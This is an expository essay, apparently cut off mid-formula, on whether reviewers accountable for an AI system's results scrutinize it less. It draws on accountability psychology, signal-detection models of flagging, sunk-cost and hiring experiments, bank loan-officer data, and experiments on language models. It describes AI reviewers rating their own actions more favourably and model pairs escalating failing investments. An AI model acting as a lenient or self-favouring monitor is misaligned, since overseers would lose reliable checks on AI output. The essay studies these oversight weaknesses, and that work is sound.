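# Does a reviewer who answers for an AI system's results scrutinize it less?

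## What it means for a reviewer to answer for the outcome

Organisations that rely on AI systems usually want somebody to check the output before it can do harm. A reviewer is a person or another AI system that checks an AI system's output or conduct and can accept it, correct it or stop it. An owner is whoever built, chose or runs the system and takes the credit or the blame for its results. One person often fills both roles. For example, a manager at an insurance company might choose an AI tool to draft decisions on claims and also sign off the drafts. Her bosses judge her by the tool's performance, including how fast claims move and how many customers complain. If the tool keeps getting one kind of claim wrong, she is well placed to notice, but she would then have to tell her bosses that she bought the wrong tool.

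Answering for an AI system's results could make a reviewer either less careful or more careful. She may approve doubtful drafts because each rejection makes the system she bought look worse, or she may read every line twice because she will be held responsible for any wrongly denied claim she signed. Most of the evidence comes from people who review other people's work or projects, and only a small part comes from reviewers of AI.

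It is ordinary for the person who reviews an AI system's results to also answer for them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at once. Its example is a radiologist who works with a diagnostic system, overrides its wrong outputs and reports the pattern of errors to the people who maintain it.

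### Making, choosing, gaining and taking the blame

The phrase "conflict of interest" lumps together several ties between a reviewer and the work, and they need not pull in the same direction.

An engineer at the vendor, rather than the manager, made the tool. When that engineer checks it, the check is self-review, which means review by someone who helped make the thing under review. Authorship might distort judgment even with no money or reputation at stake. Psychologists call it an ownership effect when people value a thing more because they made or possess it. A possible counterpart in AI models is self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. But makers know which parts they rushed, so authorship could also help them find faults.

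A reviewer who chose the tool may, because she chose it, put more into it even when it is failing, a hazard called escalation of commitment. A successor who inherits the tool has the same job but didn't make that choice. Banks that rotate their loan officers use this difference by handing loans to officers who didn't approve them.

A reviewer may also gain from approving the system's work. If her bonus depends on the number of claims she closes, every rejected draft costs her money, even when she was right to reject it. She is blamed only if the work fails and somebody finds out. A contractor who earns a fee for each approved draft and leaves before the complaints come in has that gain but escapes the blame. A compliance officer who never wanted the tool and earns nothing from it, but will lose her job if it fails, faces only the blame. We should not expect these two to review alike. The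 compliance officer is tempted toward blame avoidance, which means choosing what is easiest to defend afterwards over what seems best.

An independent reviewer did not make the tool under review and does not gain or lose from its approval. The reviewer may still have to answer for a careless review, but this is different from answering for whether the tool succeeds.

### Answering for results and answering for method

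Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on how to manage intelligence analysts, break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. The "for what" part matters most here. Under outcome accountability, people answer for how things turned out, so the manager's bosses look at the complaint figures and don't care how she got them. Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a judgment, whatever the result, so her bosses ask what she checked on each draft and don't hold a disaster against her if no reasonable check would have caught it.

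Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that whether either kind improves judgment depends heavily on how people are held accountable. Accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People examine their own reasoning most critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if that audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about the reasoning than about a particular answer and has a legitimate reason to ask.

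In an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The worst case he described is when people must answer for something they have already said or done and cannot undo. They then spend most of their effort on reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong, which he calls post-decisional bolstering.

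In an earlier experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some expected their answers to stay confidential. The others expected to justify their opinions, on tape, to another participant who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and some afterwards. Coders then scored how well the thoughts acknowledged and connected competing considerations. The results supported the experimenters' three predictions. People who knew the audience's views shifted their own towards them. People who didn't know the audience's views produced more complex and self-critical thoughts if they wrote them down before marking their positions. People who had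 already marked their positions mostly defended them.

Everyone who would have to justify an opinion learned so before taking a stand. The self-critics differed from the defenders in doing their thinking before they committed themselves rather than after. So warning the manager in advance that she will answer for the tool may not help much if she only starts examining its output after she has bought it. She also fails other conditions, because she knows what her bosses hope to hear and they ask about results. However, the participants in this study were giving opinions about politics and had no faulty work in front of them, so applying the finding to a person checking claims letters is an inference.

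The obvious remedy would be to make the reviewer answer for her method instead, and laboratory research mostly supports this. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists experiments in which process accountability led to better-calibrated probability estimates, wider searches for information and less escalation of commitment. On this account, outcome accountability adds stress and requires people to be right without any guidance on how.

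But the same authors doubt how well the finding applies outside experiments. Experimenters usually keep people guessing about which procedures will win approval, so the safest course is to think broadly. A real claims department has a checklist, and a reviewer who answers for following it can do so to the letter and stop there. If the checklist is poor, process accountability rewards conformity to a poor procedure. Part of the benefit may also come from respectful treatment, since the process groups typically had an interview about their reasoning, while some of the outcome groups never met anyone and just earned money for correct answers.

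The kind of task also matters. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability did better than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each cue adds its own fixed amount to the answer, but not on tasks where the cues have to be read together. Much review of AI output is probably the second kind of task, since a letter can be wrong even if every sentence in it is fine. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found that outcome accountability did better than process accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The systematic review by Aleksovska et al. (2019), which searched the literature up to 2016, covers 266 experiments, and one can find support among them for nearly any simple claim about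 accountability.

Another weakness of outcome accountability is that people can manipulate the measure they are judged by, especially when they both review the work and answer for its results. Tetlock and Mellers recount how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses required earnings to rise each year, adjusted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. They met the target at the firm's expense. Our claims manager could manipulate her results more easily. If her bosses measure the tool's error rate by counting the drafts she rejects, she can lower it by rejecting fewer.

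### Seeing a fault and reporting it

If the manager rejects fewer drafts than an outsider would, she may fail to see the faults, or she may see them and choose not to report them. These problems need different remedies. Detection ability is how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work. The flagging threshold is how probable a fault must seem before the reviewer reports it.

The distinction comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory needs two observed rates: H, the share of faulty items the reviewer flags, and FA, the share of sound items the reviewer flags by mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas for a person checking AI-assisted work:

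d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The quantity d′ measures how well the reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, and c measures how reluctant the reviewer is to flag anything. A reviewer who catches 64% of faults and wrongly flags 13% of sound work has a d′ of about 1.5, and so does one who catches 40% and wrongly flags 4%. The second reviewer misses far more faults but is no worse at telling faulty work from sound work.

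Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who must say which countries are building nuclear weapons. All three read the evidence equally well. One hates false alarms and misses many real programmes, another would accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the third weighs the two errors equally. Pressure will change which mistakes they make. But the mistakes occur because innocent and guilty countries can look alike, and pressure cannot reduce that overlap unless it also changes what information the analysts gather or how they process it.

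Recent experiments on AI show that a reviewer's threshold for rejecting work can shift while the share of errors it catches barely changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error. They varied how much the recommending assistant appeared to say about its own checking. The reviewers caught 99.3% of errors when the assistant gave no such account and all of them when it gave the most elaborate one. But in the model most prone to the effect, false rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The two Anthropic models barely changed. The evidence against each error was always on the screen, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers find hidden faults, and none of the reviewers had a stake in the answer. The results still show why a single accuracy score is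 a poor way to judge a reviewer.

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The experimental conditions changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect.

Accountability may improve detection if a reviewer expects searching questions and so reads more and thinks harder. It may simply shift the reviewer's threshold for flagging a problem if they fear the consequences of one particular error.

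### A simple model of when to flag

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the shift in threshold. The manager looks at a draft and estimates the probability p that it contains a fault. If she flags a sound draft, she faces a penalty F for the false alarm. If she flags a faulty draft, she faces R, the embarrassment of admitting a fault in something she chose. If she passes a faulty draft, there is a probability q that someone later exposes the fault, in which case she takes blame B.

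Flagging therefore costs her, on average, pR + (1 − p)F. Passing costs her pqB. She flags when passing is the more expensive choice, and rearranging gives:

p(qB − R) > (1 − p)F

As long as qB is larger than R, this means she flags when

p > F / (F + qB − R)

If qB is no larger than R, she never flags at all, however sure she is.

To see how this affects review, suppose F is 1 and the manager reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are faulty. Her detection ability stays at a d′ of 1.5 throughout, under the textbook assumption of two equally wide bell curves.

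| Blame B | Chance of exposure q | Embarrassment R | Flags when p exceeds | Faults caught, of 100 | Sound drafts flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 17% | 64 | 114 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 40 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | never | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 2% | 97 | 588 |

In the first row, she has no pride invested in the tool. If flagging a fault causes her some embarrassment, her threshold doubles and she lets 60 faults through instead of 36. If the chance of exposure also falls from 0.5 to 0.3, she flags nothing, because the expected blame for a miss (0.3 × 10) no longer exceeds the certain embarrassment of flagging. With blame at 100 and no embarrassment, she flags almost anything that looks slightly odd. This defensive over-flagging produces 685 flags, 588 of them false, and whoever has to deal with them will probably stop reading them.

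Better detection, by contrast, reduces both kinds of error. If d′ rises to 2.5 and the incentives stay as they are in the first row, she catches 84 faults and flags only 62 sound drafts. But detection and the threshold are not fully separate in practice. A reviewer who will never flag has no reason to look, since nothing she finds would change what she does. Incentives that distort the threshold badly enough will therefore eventually worsen detection too.

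Whether any of these thresholds is too high depends on the harm to other people, which she leaves out of her calculation. If a faulty letter does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, whether or not anyone traces it back to her, the right threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. By that standard, the thresholds in the first three rows are too lenient and the one in the last row is too strict. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule for setting the best threshold, based on how common faults are and how much good or harm each right or wrong call does. The manager's rule has the same form, but it uses the consequences for her instead of the consequences for everyone.

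Different ties between reviewer and work change different terms. Having chosen or made the tool raises R, and may also lower p if she sincerely thinks better of the tool because it is hers. A bonus for closing claims raises F, since a false alarm now costs her money, and raises R, because flagging a real fault delays the same bonus. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, which would have the same effect on reviewers with no ownership stake. F can also include fear. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because of what could happen to them if it later turns out to have been right. Jurors' verdicts on whether a doctor should have followed an algorithm can affect both F and B.

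Making the manager answer for the tool's results raises both R and B, which have opposing effects. If outsiders seldom find faults, the embarrassment matters more to her and she keeps quiet. If they are likely to find faults and the penalty is heavy, the same manager with the same tool sends back drafts that have nothing wrong with them.

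## Investment and ownership experiments on people and language models

The claims manager may go easy on the tool because she bought it, either to avoid embarrassment or because she thinks well of it. Psychologists have studied this kind of attachment since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to invest in imaginary companies. The human experiments in this section involve money, job performance and flat-pack furniture, so they bear on AI review only by analogy. The closest analogy comes from managers who rated people they had hired. One team has also run the best-known investment experiment on a language model.

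### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Each participant read ten years of figures for two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and gave $10 million of research money to one of them. They then saw results from five years later. For some participants, the division they had funded had recovered while the other kept losing money, and for the rest it was the other way round. Staw fixed these results in advance, so they did not reflect how well anyone had chosen. Participants then divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked, and Staw measured how much went to the division they had funded first.

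Half the participants made the first decision themselves, while the other half read that another executive had already made it. To make the first group feel responsible, Staw had them write their names on the case materials and briefly justify their choice.

Participants who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. In each of the other three groups, the division funded earlier received between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The key comparison is between the two groups that got bad news. A struggling division may need research money, so giving it a lot is not in itself a mistake, but its needs are the same whoever funded it first. Escalation of commitment originally referred to this pattern, in which people invested the most when they had made the first choice themselves and it had gone badly.

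The design doesn't rule out that people in the own-choice group kept believing in their division for the same reasons they picked it, rather than to save face. They had all studied the figures and preferred that division, whereas many people in the inherited-choice group would presumably have preferred the other one. The claims manager likewise bought the tool because she thought it was good. Her optimism may be a fair reading of what she knows, but it will still make her slower to suspect a fault.

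### Later attempts to repeat the result

Singer and Singer (1986) reran only the group that made its own choice and got bad news. They saw no escalation, as participants either cut the money going to their earlier choice or split the new funds about evenly. But the study had no group that inherited the earlier choice, so it could not show whether people who made the choice gave it more money than people who inherited it would have.

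Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) made a larger attempt, published in the *Economics and Business Review*. They translated Staw's materials into Polish, recruited 425 people and dropped those who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly. This left 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had, and gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well. Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference, after either good or bad news. Only 40 people took the easy option of splitting the money equally, so lack of effort is not an obvious explanation.

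Staw's choosers had to justify their decision, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step because explaining a choice also makes people remember the material better. The justification may have been what committed people to their choice, much as marking down an opinion did in the experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger. A manager who wrote a business case for her tool is more like Staw's students than like the Polish participants, who moved a slider on a screen without having to explain why.

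Other results are mixed. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad news both increased escalation, but that it could occur without them. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as failed. It lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study with its analysis fixed beforehand, reported partial support for Staw.

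The published literature as a whole gives Staw more support. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed it in a 2012 meta-analysis and a further review in 2018. But if journals have been less willing to publish studies that found no effect, the average across published studies will be too high, which is one reason to give large replications extra weight. The effect probably exists under some conditions, but it is too unreliable to predict that any particular buyer of an AI tool will keep spending money on one that isn't working.

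The practical advice drawn from Staw is to have someone else make the later decisions. Most of the research behind this advice had used students, so Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested it in a working organisation and found conditional support. New bank executives also write off bad loans that their predecessors had kept on the books, which suggests that the advice may help.

### Money already spent

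Handing the review to a successor helps only if the bias comes from having chosen the tool. It may instead come from sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that nobody can get back. Textbook economics holds that sunk costs should not affect what one does next. If they do distort judgment, they could also bias a successor who never chose the tool but knows what was spent on it.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, showed the effect with real purchases. They had a university theatre charge its first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8, assigned at random. Over the first five plays, buyers who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8, although everyone held the same tickets. The difference faded over the second half of the season.

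In their best-known questionnaire, participants imagined running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival started selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last 10% to finish. Another 60 people had to decide whether to spend their last $1 million starting such a plane from scratch, against the same rival, and only 10 said yes.

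Thaler (1980) had already offered an explanation, which Arkes and Blumer set out with the example of two friends and a football game in a blizzard. One friend won a ticket and the other paid for one. Write v(x) for how good or bad a gain or loss x feels. Suppose the pleasure of the game, v(g), exactly cancels the misery of the storm, v(−c). The friend with the free ticket then doesn't care whether they go. The friend who paid a price p compares two options:

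Stay home: v(−p)

Go: v(g) + v(−(c + p))

People feel each extra loss less sharply when they have already lost something. Sitting through the storm after paying for the ticket therefore feels less bad than the two losses would separately, which favors going. On this account, people persist because further losses hurt less, whether or not they want to prove their earlier decision right.

Arkes and Blumer found mixed evidence on whether it matters whose project it is. When they described the plane as belonging to "Acme Airline Company" rather than to the participant, the share who would finish it fell from 85% to 64%. In a question about choosing between two ski trips, it made no difference whether participants had paid for the trips or won them. The plane result is a reason to doubt that appointing an outsider would fix the problem, since most people still wanted to finish a doomed plane that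 had nothing to do with them. Białek and colleagues describe related work by Olivola (2018), who found that people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it.

Sunk costs also changed what people believed. Participants who were told the plane was almost complete put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 among those who considered starting afresh. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the spending or justified it afterward. The optimism itself matters for a reviewer, because someone who overrates a tool will dismiss a strange sentence in a claims letter as a quirk.

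Teaching students about sunk costs did not help either. Economics students who had covered the topic in lectures that semester were about as likely to choose the more expensive, less enjoyable ski trip as psychology students who had never taken economics.

### When persisting makes sense

Many apparent cases of escalation are defensible. Arkes and Blumer report Northcraft and Wolf's (1984) argument that someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, since each minute brings the bus closer. Past spending can also justify continuing when it has bought something useful. If the manager's firm has spent six months adapting a claims tool to its own policies, the remaining work may cost less than starting again with a competitor, in which case it would be a mistake to abandon the tool because its first results were poor.

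Whether a project is worth continuing depends on its future costs and returns. The manager may well know more about both than an outsider does, but she also has her own reasons to continue. If her bosses punish people who change their minds, continuing may be sensible for her even if it is expensive for the firm. An outsider who sees only her decision cannot tell whether she based it on what she knows about the project or on her own interests.

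This defence applies to keeping the tool but gives her no reason to pass a faulty draft. A firm can be right to keep a system that gets 5% of claims wrong, provided somebody catches those errors. The investment experiments measure how people decide about a whole project. They are weak evidence of whether people notice errors in its output, so the experiments on performance ratings are a better guide.

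### Managers who grade the people they hired

Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) applied Staw's design to a promotion instead of an investment. Students played a vice-president of a retail chain and promoted one of three fictitious candidates to manage a store. They then received figures that showed the new manager doing badly. A control group saw the same figures but read that a predecessor had made the promotion. Students who had chosen the manager themselves gave him larger raises, rated his potential higher and forecast better sales than the control group did.

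This does not show whether the choosers were too kind or the control group too harsh. Schoorman (1988) provides better evidence from real supervisors in a large public organisation. He compared three kinds of employee: those the supervisor had no part in hiring, those the supervisor had wanted to hire, and those hired over the supervisor's objection. Compared with employees they had no part in hiring, supervisors gave higher ratings to those they had wanted and, by a smaller margin, lower ratings to those they had opposed. But the supervisors may have recognised real talent at interview, and Schoorman had no independent measure of how well the employees worked.

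Angelovski, Brandts and Sola (2016), in *Hiring and escalation bias in subjective performance evaluations*, supplied that measure. In each session of their laboratory experiment, five students acted as managers. Each read the personality questionnaires of six job candidates and recommended one, who joined the manager's team. The team also included one candidate the manager had passed over and one employee who had been there from the start. All three answered two open questions about a business case, and the manager graded their answers from 0 to 100. Those grades determined how the three shared €36, so favouring one employee reduced the others' pay. Afterwards three experts graded the same answers without knowing who had written them or whom the manager had picked.

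The managers rated everyone more generously than the experts did, and were far more generous to their own picks, giving them 72 on average compared with the experts' 56. The candidates' scores on the five personality traits did not predict how well they did, so the managers had no good reason to expect better work from the person they had chosen. This largely answers the objection that people who choose a candidate know something others don't.

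The experimenters then tried two changes. In one version, the managers answered the case questions themselves before grading. In the other, they lost pay for each point their grades differed from the experts' average. The table shows by how many points the managers' average grade exceeded the experts' in each version.

| Version | Employee the manager picked | Employee already on the team | Employee the manager passed over |
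|---|---|---|---|
| Managers on flat pay | 16.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Managers did the task first | 6.3 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Managers paid for accuracy | 7.3 | 11.0 | 2.2 |

Both changes removed the special treatment of the manager's own pick, measured as a share of the total marks the manager gave out. But a bias then appeared against the employee the manager had passed over. It was clear when managers were paid for accuracy and weak when they had done the task first. These employees still got slightly higher grades than the experts gave them, but managers were even more generous to their colleagues.

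Paying a manager for accurate reviews makes her answerable for the quality of the review rather than the success of the person hired. The equivalent for a reviewer of AI would be a bonus for agreeing with a blind second check of the same drafts. The bonus would probably make her less lenient towards the tool she bought, but it might not make her fair to the rival tool she rejected if her firm also used that one.

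In the version where managers did the task first, those who did it better showed more bias, although this result comes from just 30 managers. Angelovski and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains it.

Employees already on the team also graded their new colleagues, though they had made no hiring decision and gained nothing from their grades. They knew whom the manager had wanted, and when managers were on flat pay, they gave the manager's pick 67 on average and the passed-over colleague 53. The experts gave both about 56. The employees favored the manager's pick in the same way when managers did the task first, but not when managers were paid for accuracy, a change the experimenters could not fully explain. So a colleague who had nothing to do with buying the claims tool may still grade it generously if she knows that her boss chose it. Keeping the reviewer out of the choice works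 better if the reviewer also doesn't know who made it.

Other studies also found that people favour their own picks, but the results differ on whether people mark down those they didn't pick. The 210 participants in *Bias in performance ratings* (2008) inflated their ratings of the candidate they had selected but did not mark down the one they had rejected. In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias*, Kramer and Maas (2020) found that managers rated employees they had recommended for promotion higher than those they had advised against promoting.

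These experiments are more useful evidence about AI review than the investment experiments, because managers judged finished work, there was an outside standard to compare their judgments with, and the favouritism appeared in several studies. But a grade out of 100 doesn't show whether a manager who favoured her own hire missed the faults in his work or noticed and excused them. None of these experiments planted known errors and counted how many the managers found.

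### Things people made themselves

Making a tool ties a person to it differently than choosing one does. The best-known evidence on making comes from *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012). In one experiment, some participants assembled a plain IKEA storage box, while others inspected an identical one that was already assembled. Each then bid on their box under rules that made it best to bid the most they were willing to pay. Builders bid 78 cents on average and non-builders bid 48 cents.

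In another experiment, people who had folded an origami crane or frog would pay about 23 cents for it, while others would pay about 5 cents for the same clumsy object and 27 cents for origami by experts. The makers therefore valued their own work almost as highly as others valued expert work. They also expected others to share their opinion, which suggests that they did not know they were biased, and a reviewer with the same unnoticed bias may not think to ask for a second opinion.

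The effect disappeared when people built something and then took it apart. It also depended on finishing. Participants who completed a box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop before the last steps bid $0.59. An engineer may therefore criticize a half-built system better than one she has just completed, but experiments with furniture are only weak evidence for that.

The experiments also measured how much people liked what they had made by how much they would pay for it. A maker might pay extra for her own paper crane and still be able to point out every crooked fold. Her higher bid is therefore weak evidence that she would miss a fault if asked to look for one.

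People who use AI models often do something between choosing a result and making one. Somebody who asks a model for a report and then guides it through four revisions has put in some effort but written little of the text. An experimenter could test whether that effort is enough to bias her by planting errors in the finished report, giving it to her and to a stranger who also sees her requests, and counting how many errors each of them finds and reports. If the requester finds fewer, her effort has reduced her ability to detect errors. If both find the same number but she reports fewer, her effort has raised her threshold for reporting them.

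### Staw's experiment on a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025. In half of 2,000 trials, the model first chose which division would receive $10 million and later divided another $20 million. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive who inherited a predecessor's choice. On average, the model gave the division funded earlier the following amounts:

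| Who made the earlier choice | News about that division | Given to it, of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Bad | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Bad | $5.18 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

The model mostly moved money away from whatever was failing. After bad results, it gave about half a million dollars less to its own earlier choice than to a predecessor's, the reverse of what Staw found in people. The gap is small but statistically clear because the model's answers varied little from trial to trial.

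This experiment is not enough to conclude that AI models are immune. When the model made the first choice, the prompt also included a warning that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. The inherited-choice prompt had no such warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra severity came from the warning or from having made the choice. The prompts also stayed close to Staw's original case, down to the division names, so a model trained on management textbooks may have recognised the exercise and given the approved answer.

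In a second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It supported plans to reinvest in a failing division in none of 500 trials. When the division was doing well, it still supported only 5.6% of plans to reinvest, but 85.8% of plans to move money out. It seems to have tended to reject reinvestment regardless of results, so its rejections for failing divisions are weak evidence of good judgment.

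Barkett and colleagues then let two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about their failing investment. When the prompt described the two as equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials, or 99.2%. When one was the sole decision-maker and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%. If this result holds up, it counts against the idea that a second model will correct the first. However, in every trial the models received bad news about a choice of their own, so the study cannot show that having made the choice caused the escalation. The paper also gives the consumer division's average share of the money as 99.2% among equals and 46.2% in the hierarchy, the same numbers as the escalation rates, but reports an overall average of 48.7%. Two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would give about 73%. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the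 difference between equals and hierarchy is worth retesting rather than relying on.

The last study has the most striking result but the weakest design. In 2,000 trials, the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a competing one was gaining. The prompt added that the vice-president held stock options tied to the declining division, feared for his job and reputation, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college fees to pay. The model had to divide $50 million and gave the declining division 68.95% on average.

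The study had no control condition, since every trial used the same role and the researchers compared the result with an even split. An unbiased executive would not split the money evenly when one division is sinking, and in the first study the same model gave failing divisions only about a quarter of the money. So the true effect of the role could be larger than the comparison suggests. The study also doesn't show what caused the effect. The model had made no earlier decision of its own and only read that its character had. The character's stock options alone would give him a reason to favour the declining division even if he had never championed it, which is an ordinary conflict of interest rather than a sunk cost. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rerunning the scenario with the options tied to the other division, and again with a newly appointed vice-president who held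 the original options.

Even so, the result is a reason to write reviewer prompts carefully. If a developer tells an AI reviewer that it is the proud architect of the system it is checking, the model may act as if it has a stake in the answer. Self-attribution bias is different because it can occur without the prompt assigning such a role.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sunk-cost scenarios on three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and pooled them with scenarios for three other judgment biases, including anchoring on irrelevant numbers. Adding a trigger for one of the biases to an otherwise identical question moved the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt meant to counteract the biases made accuracy on these questions slightly worse, much as having just studied sunk costs did not keep the economics students from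 making the error.

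## Bank officers who assess the loans they manage

Bank lending comes closer to showing how many faults a biased reviewer lets through than the hiring experiments, which could not show this because they had no planted errors. In many banks, one officer manages a business borrower, recommends how much to lend it and reports how risky the loan has become. Like the claims manager, she is both owner and reviewer, and a bad report on the borrower is partly a bad report on her own work. But the borrower later repays or defaults, so researchers can compare her reports with what happened, across hundreds of firms and with real careers at stake. This is still only an analogy for reviewing AI, since the officer is reviewing a company.

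### A three-year rule in Argentina

The most informative study, *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), uses internal records from a multinational bank's small and medium business division in Argentina, covering 100 loan officers and 1,248 firms. Each month, the officer in charge of a firm rated its risk. Officers could choose a rating of 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the riskiest, but the bank required a 4 or 5 once a firm had defaulted. The figures below come from this working paper and may differ from those in the published version (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010), whose abstract gives the same main conclusions without numbers.

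The researchers relied on a bank policy recommending that no officer keep the same firm for more than three years. Simply comparing ratings before and after a change of officer would have been misleading, because the bank often moved a firm to a specialist when it got into trouble. During the first two and a half years, the chance of a handover in any month was below 5%. Once an officer had kept a firm into the 34th month, there was a 58% chance of a handover within the next three months. The officer could see this date coming because it depended only on when she had taken the firm on, not on how the firm was doing.

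The researchers also needed a separate measure of each firm's condition. Argentina's central bank keeps a registry in which every lender rates its borrowers, and the typical firm in the study borrowed from seven banks. If a firm's finances visibly worsened, the other banks' ratings would get worse too. By controlling for those ratings, the researchers could measure how much the officer's rating added to what other lenders reported about the same firm that month.

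Suppose the other banks rate two firms equally, but the officer gives one a 1 and the other a 2. If her ratings contain useful information, the second firm should be more likely to default in the next 12 months. After one year with the same officer, it was about 20 percentage points more likely to default. After two years, there was no difference. At the end of the third year, with a handover near, the difference was 28 percentage points.

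The ratings had also become too favorable. They rose relative to other banks' ratings over the first two years, and then officers downgraded firms during the third. Carelessness alone would have made the ratings less accurate, but not more favorable.

### Hiding bad news or not looking for it

An officer in her second year might know that a firm is in trouble and not report it, which would mean that her threshold for flagging had changed. Or she might have stopped looking for trouble, which would make her less able to detect it.

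The bank's records allow a partial test. A computer program also rated each firm from its accounts, repayment history and collateral. Officers had to collect this information regularly but could not adjust the rating. Hertzberg and colleagues used this rating as a placebo, since a handover should not affect it. How well it predicted default showed no pattern as the three-year mark approached. So the firms had not become easier to predict in the third year, and officers had not stopped collecting the figures in the second.

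The researchers conclude that officers were withholding what they knew. That explanation is the more likely one, but the test does not prove it, because officers also learned from visits and from their impressions of whether a firm's managers were honest. An officer could keep sending in the accounts but stop asking awkward questions.

Other explanations fit less well. If officers were simply learning about their borrowers, the ratings should have improved steadily rather than getting worse and then recovering. The pattern also held after controlling for how busy each officer was each month. It appeared even among firms whose officer stayed past the three-year mark, so the prospect of a handover was enough to change the ratings.

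A downgrade may lead the bank to cut a firm's credit and so cause a default, but this probably explains little of the 28-point gap. The share of firms that defaulted did not change as the handover date approached, and this bank supplied only 27% of the average firm's bank debt.

As the ratings became more honest, the bank's lending to these firms rose by about 41% relative to what other banks lent them. When officers gave weak firms the same rating as strong ones, the bank could not tell which firms deserved more credit, so it lent less to the strong ones.

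### Why a successor changes the calculation

Officers had a good reason not to report bad news about their firms. The researchers could not see individual pay, so they used the number of firms an officer managed as a sign of the bank's opinion of her. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year managing it later managed about 15% fewer firms. One who downgraded a firm soon after taking it over suffered no detectable harm.

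An officer's portfolio shrank by more if her successor downgraded the firm shortly after the handover than if she had reported the problem herself. The reduction was two to four times as large according to the working paper's introduction, but four to five times according to a later section. The paper's estimates range from about 2.3 to 4.5 times, depending on the controls and on whether one counts firms or money. The exact ratio is uncertain, but in every estimate the reduction was smaller for officers who reported the problem themselves.

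Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model of reputation. In a simplified version, the bank starts out thinking that an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer's loan turns out sound with probability s, and an unskilled officer's with probability 1 − s. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability d and an unskilled one with probability 1 − d. When an officer reports that her own loan is bad, the probability that she is skilled becomes:

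(1 − s)d / [(1 − s)d + s(1 − d)]

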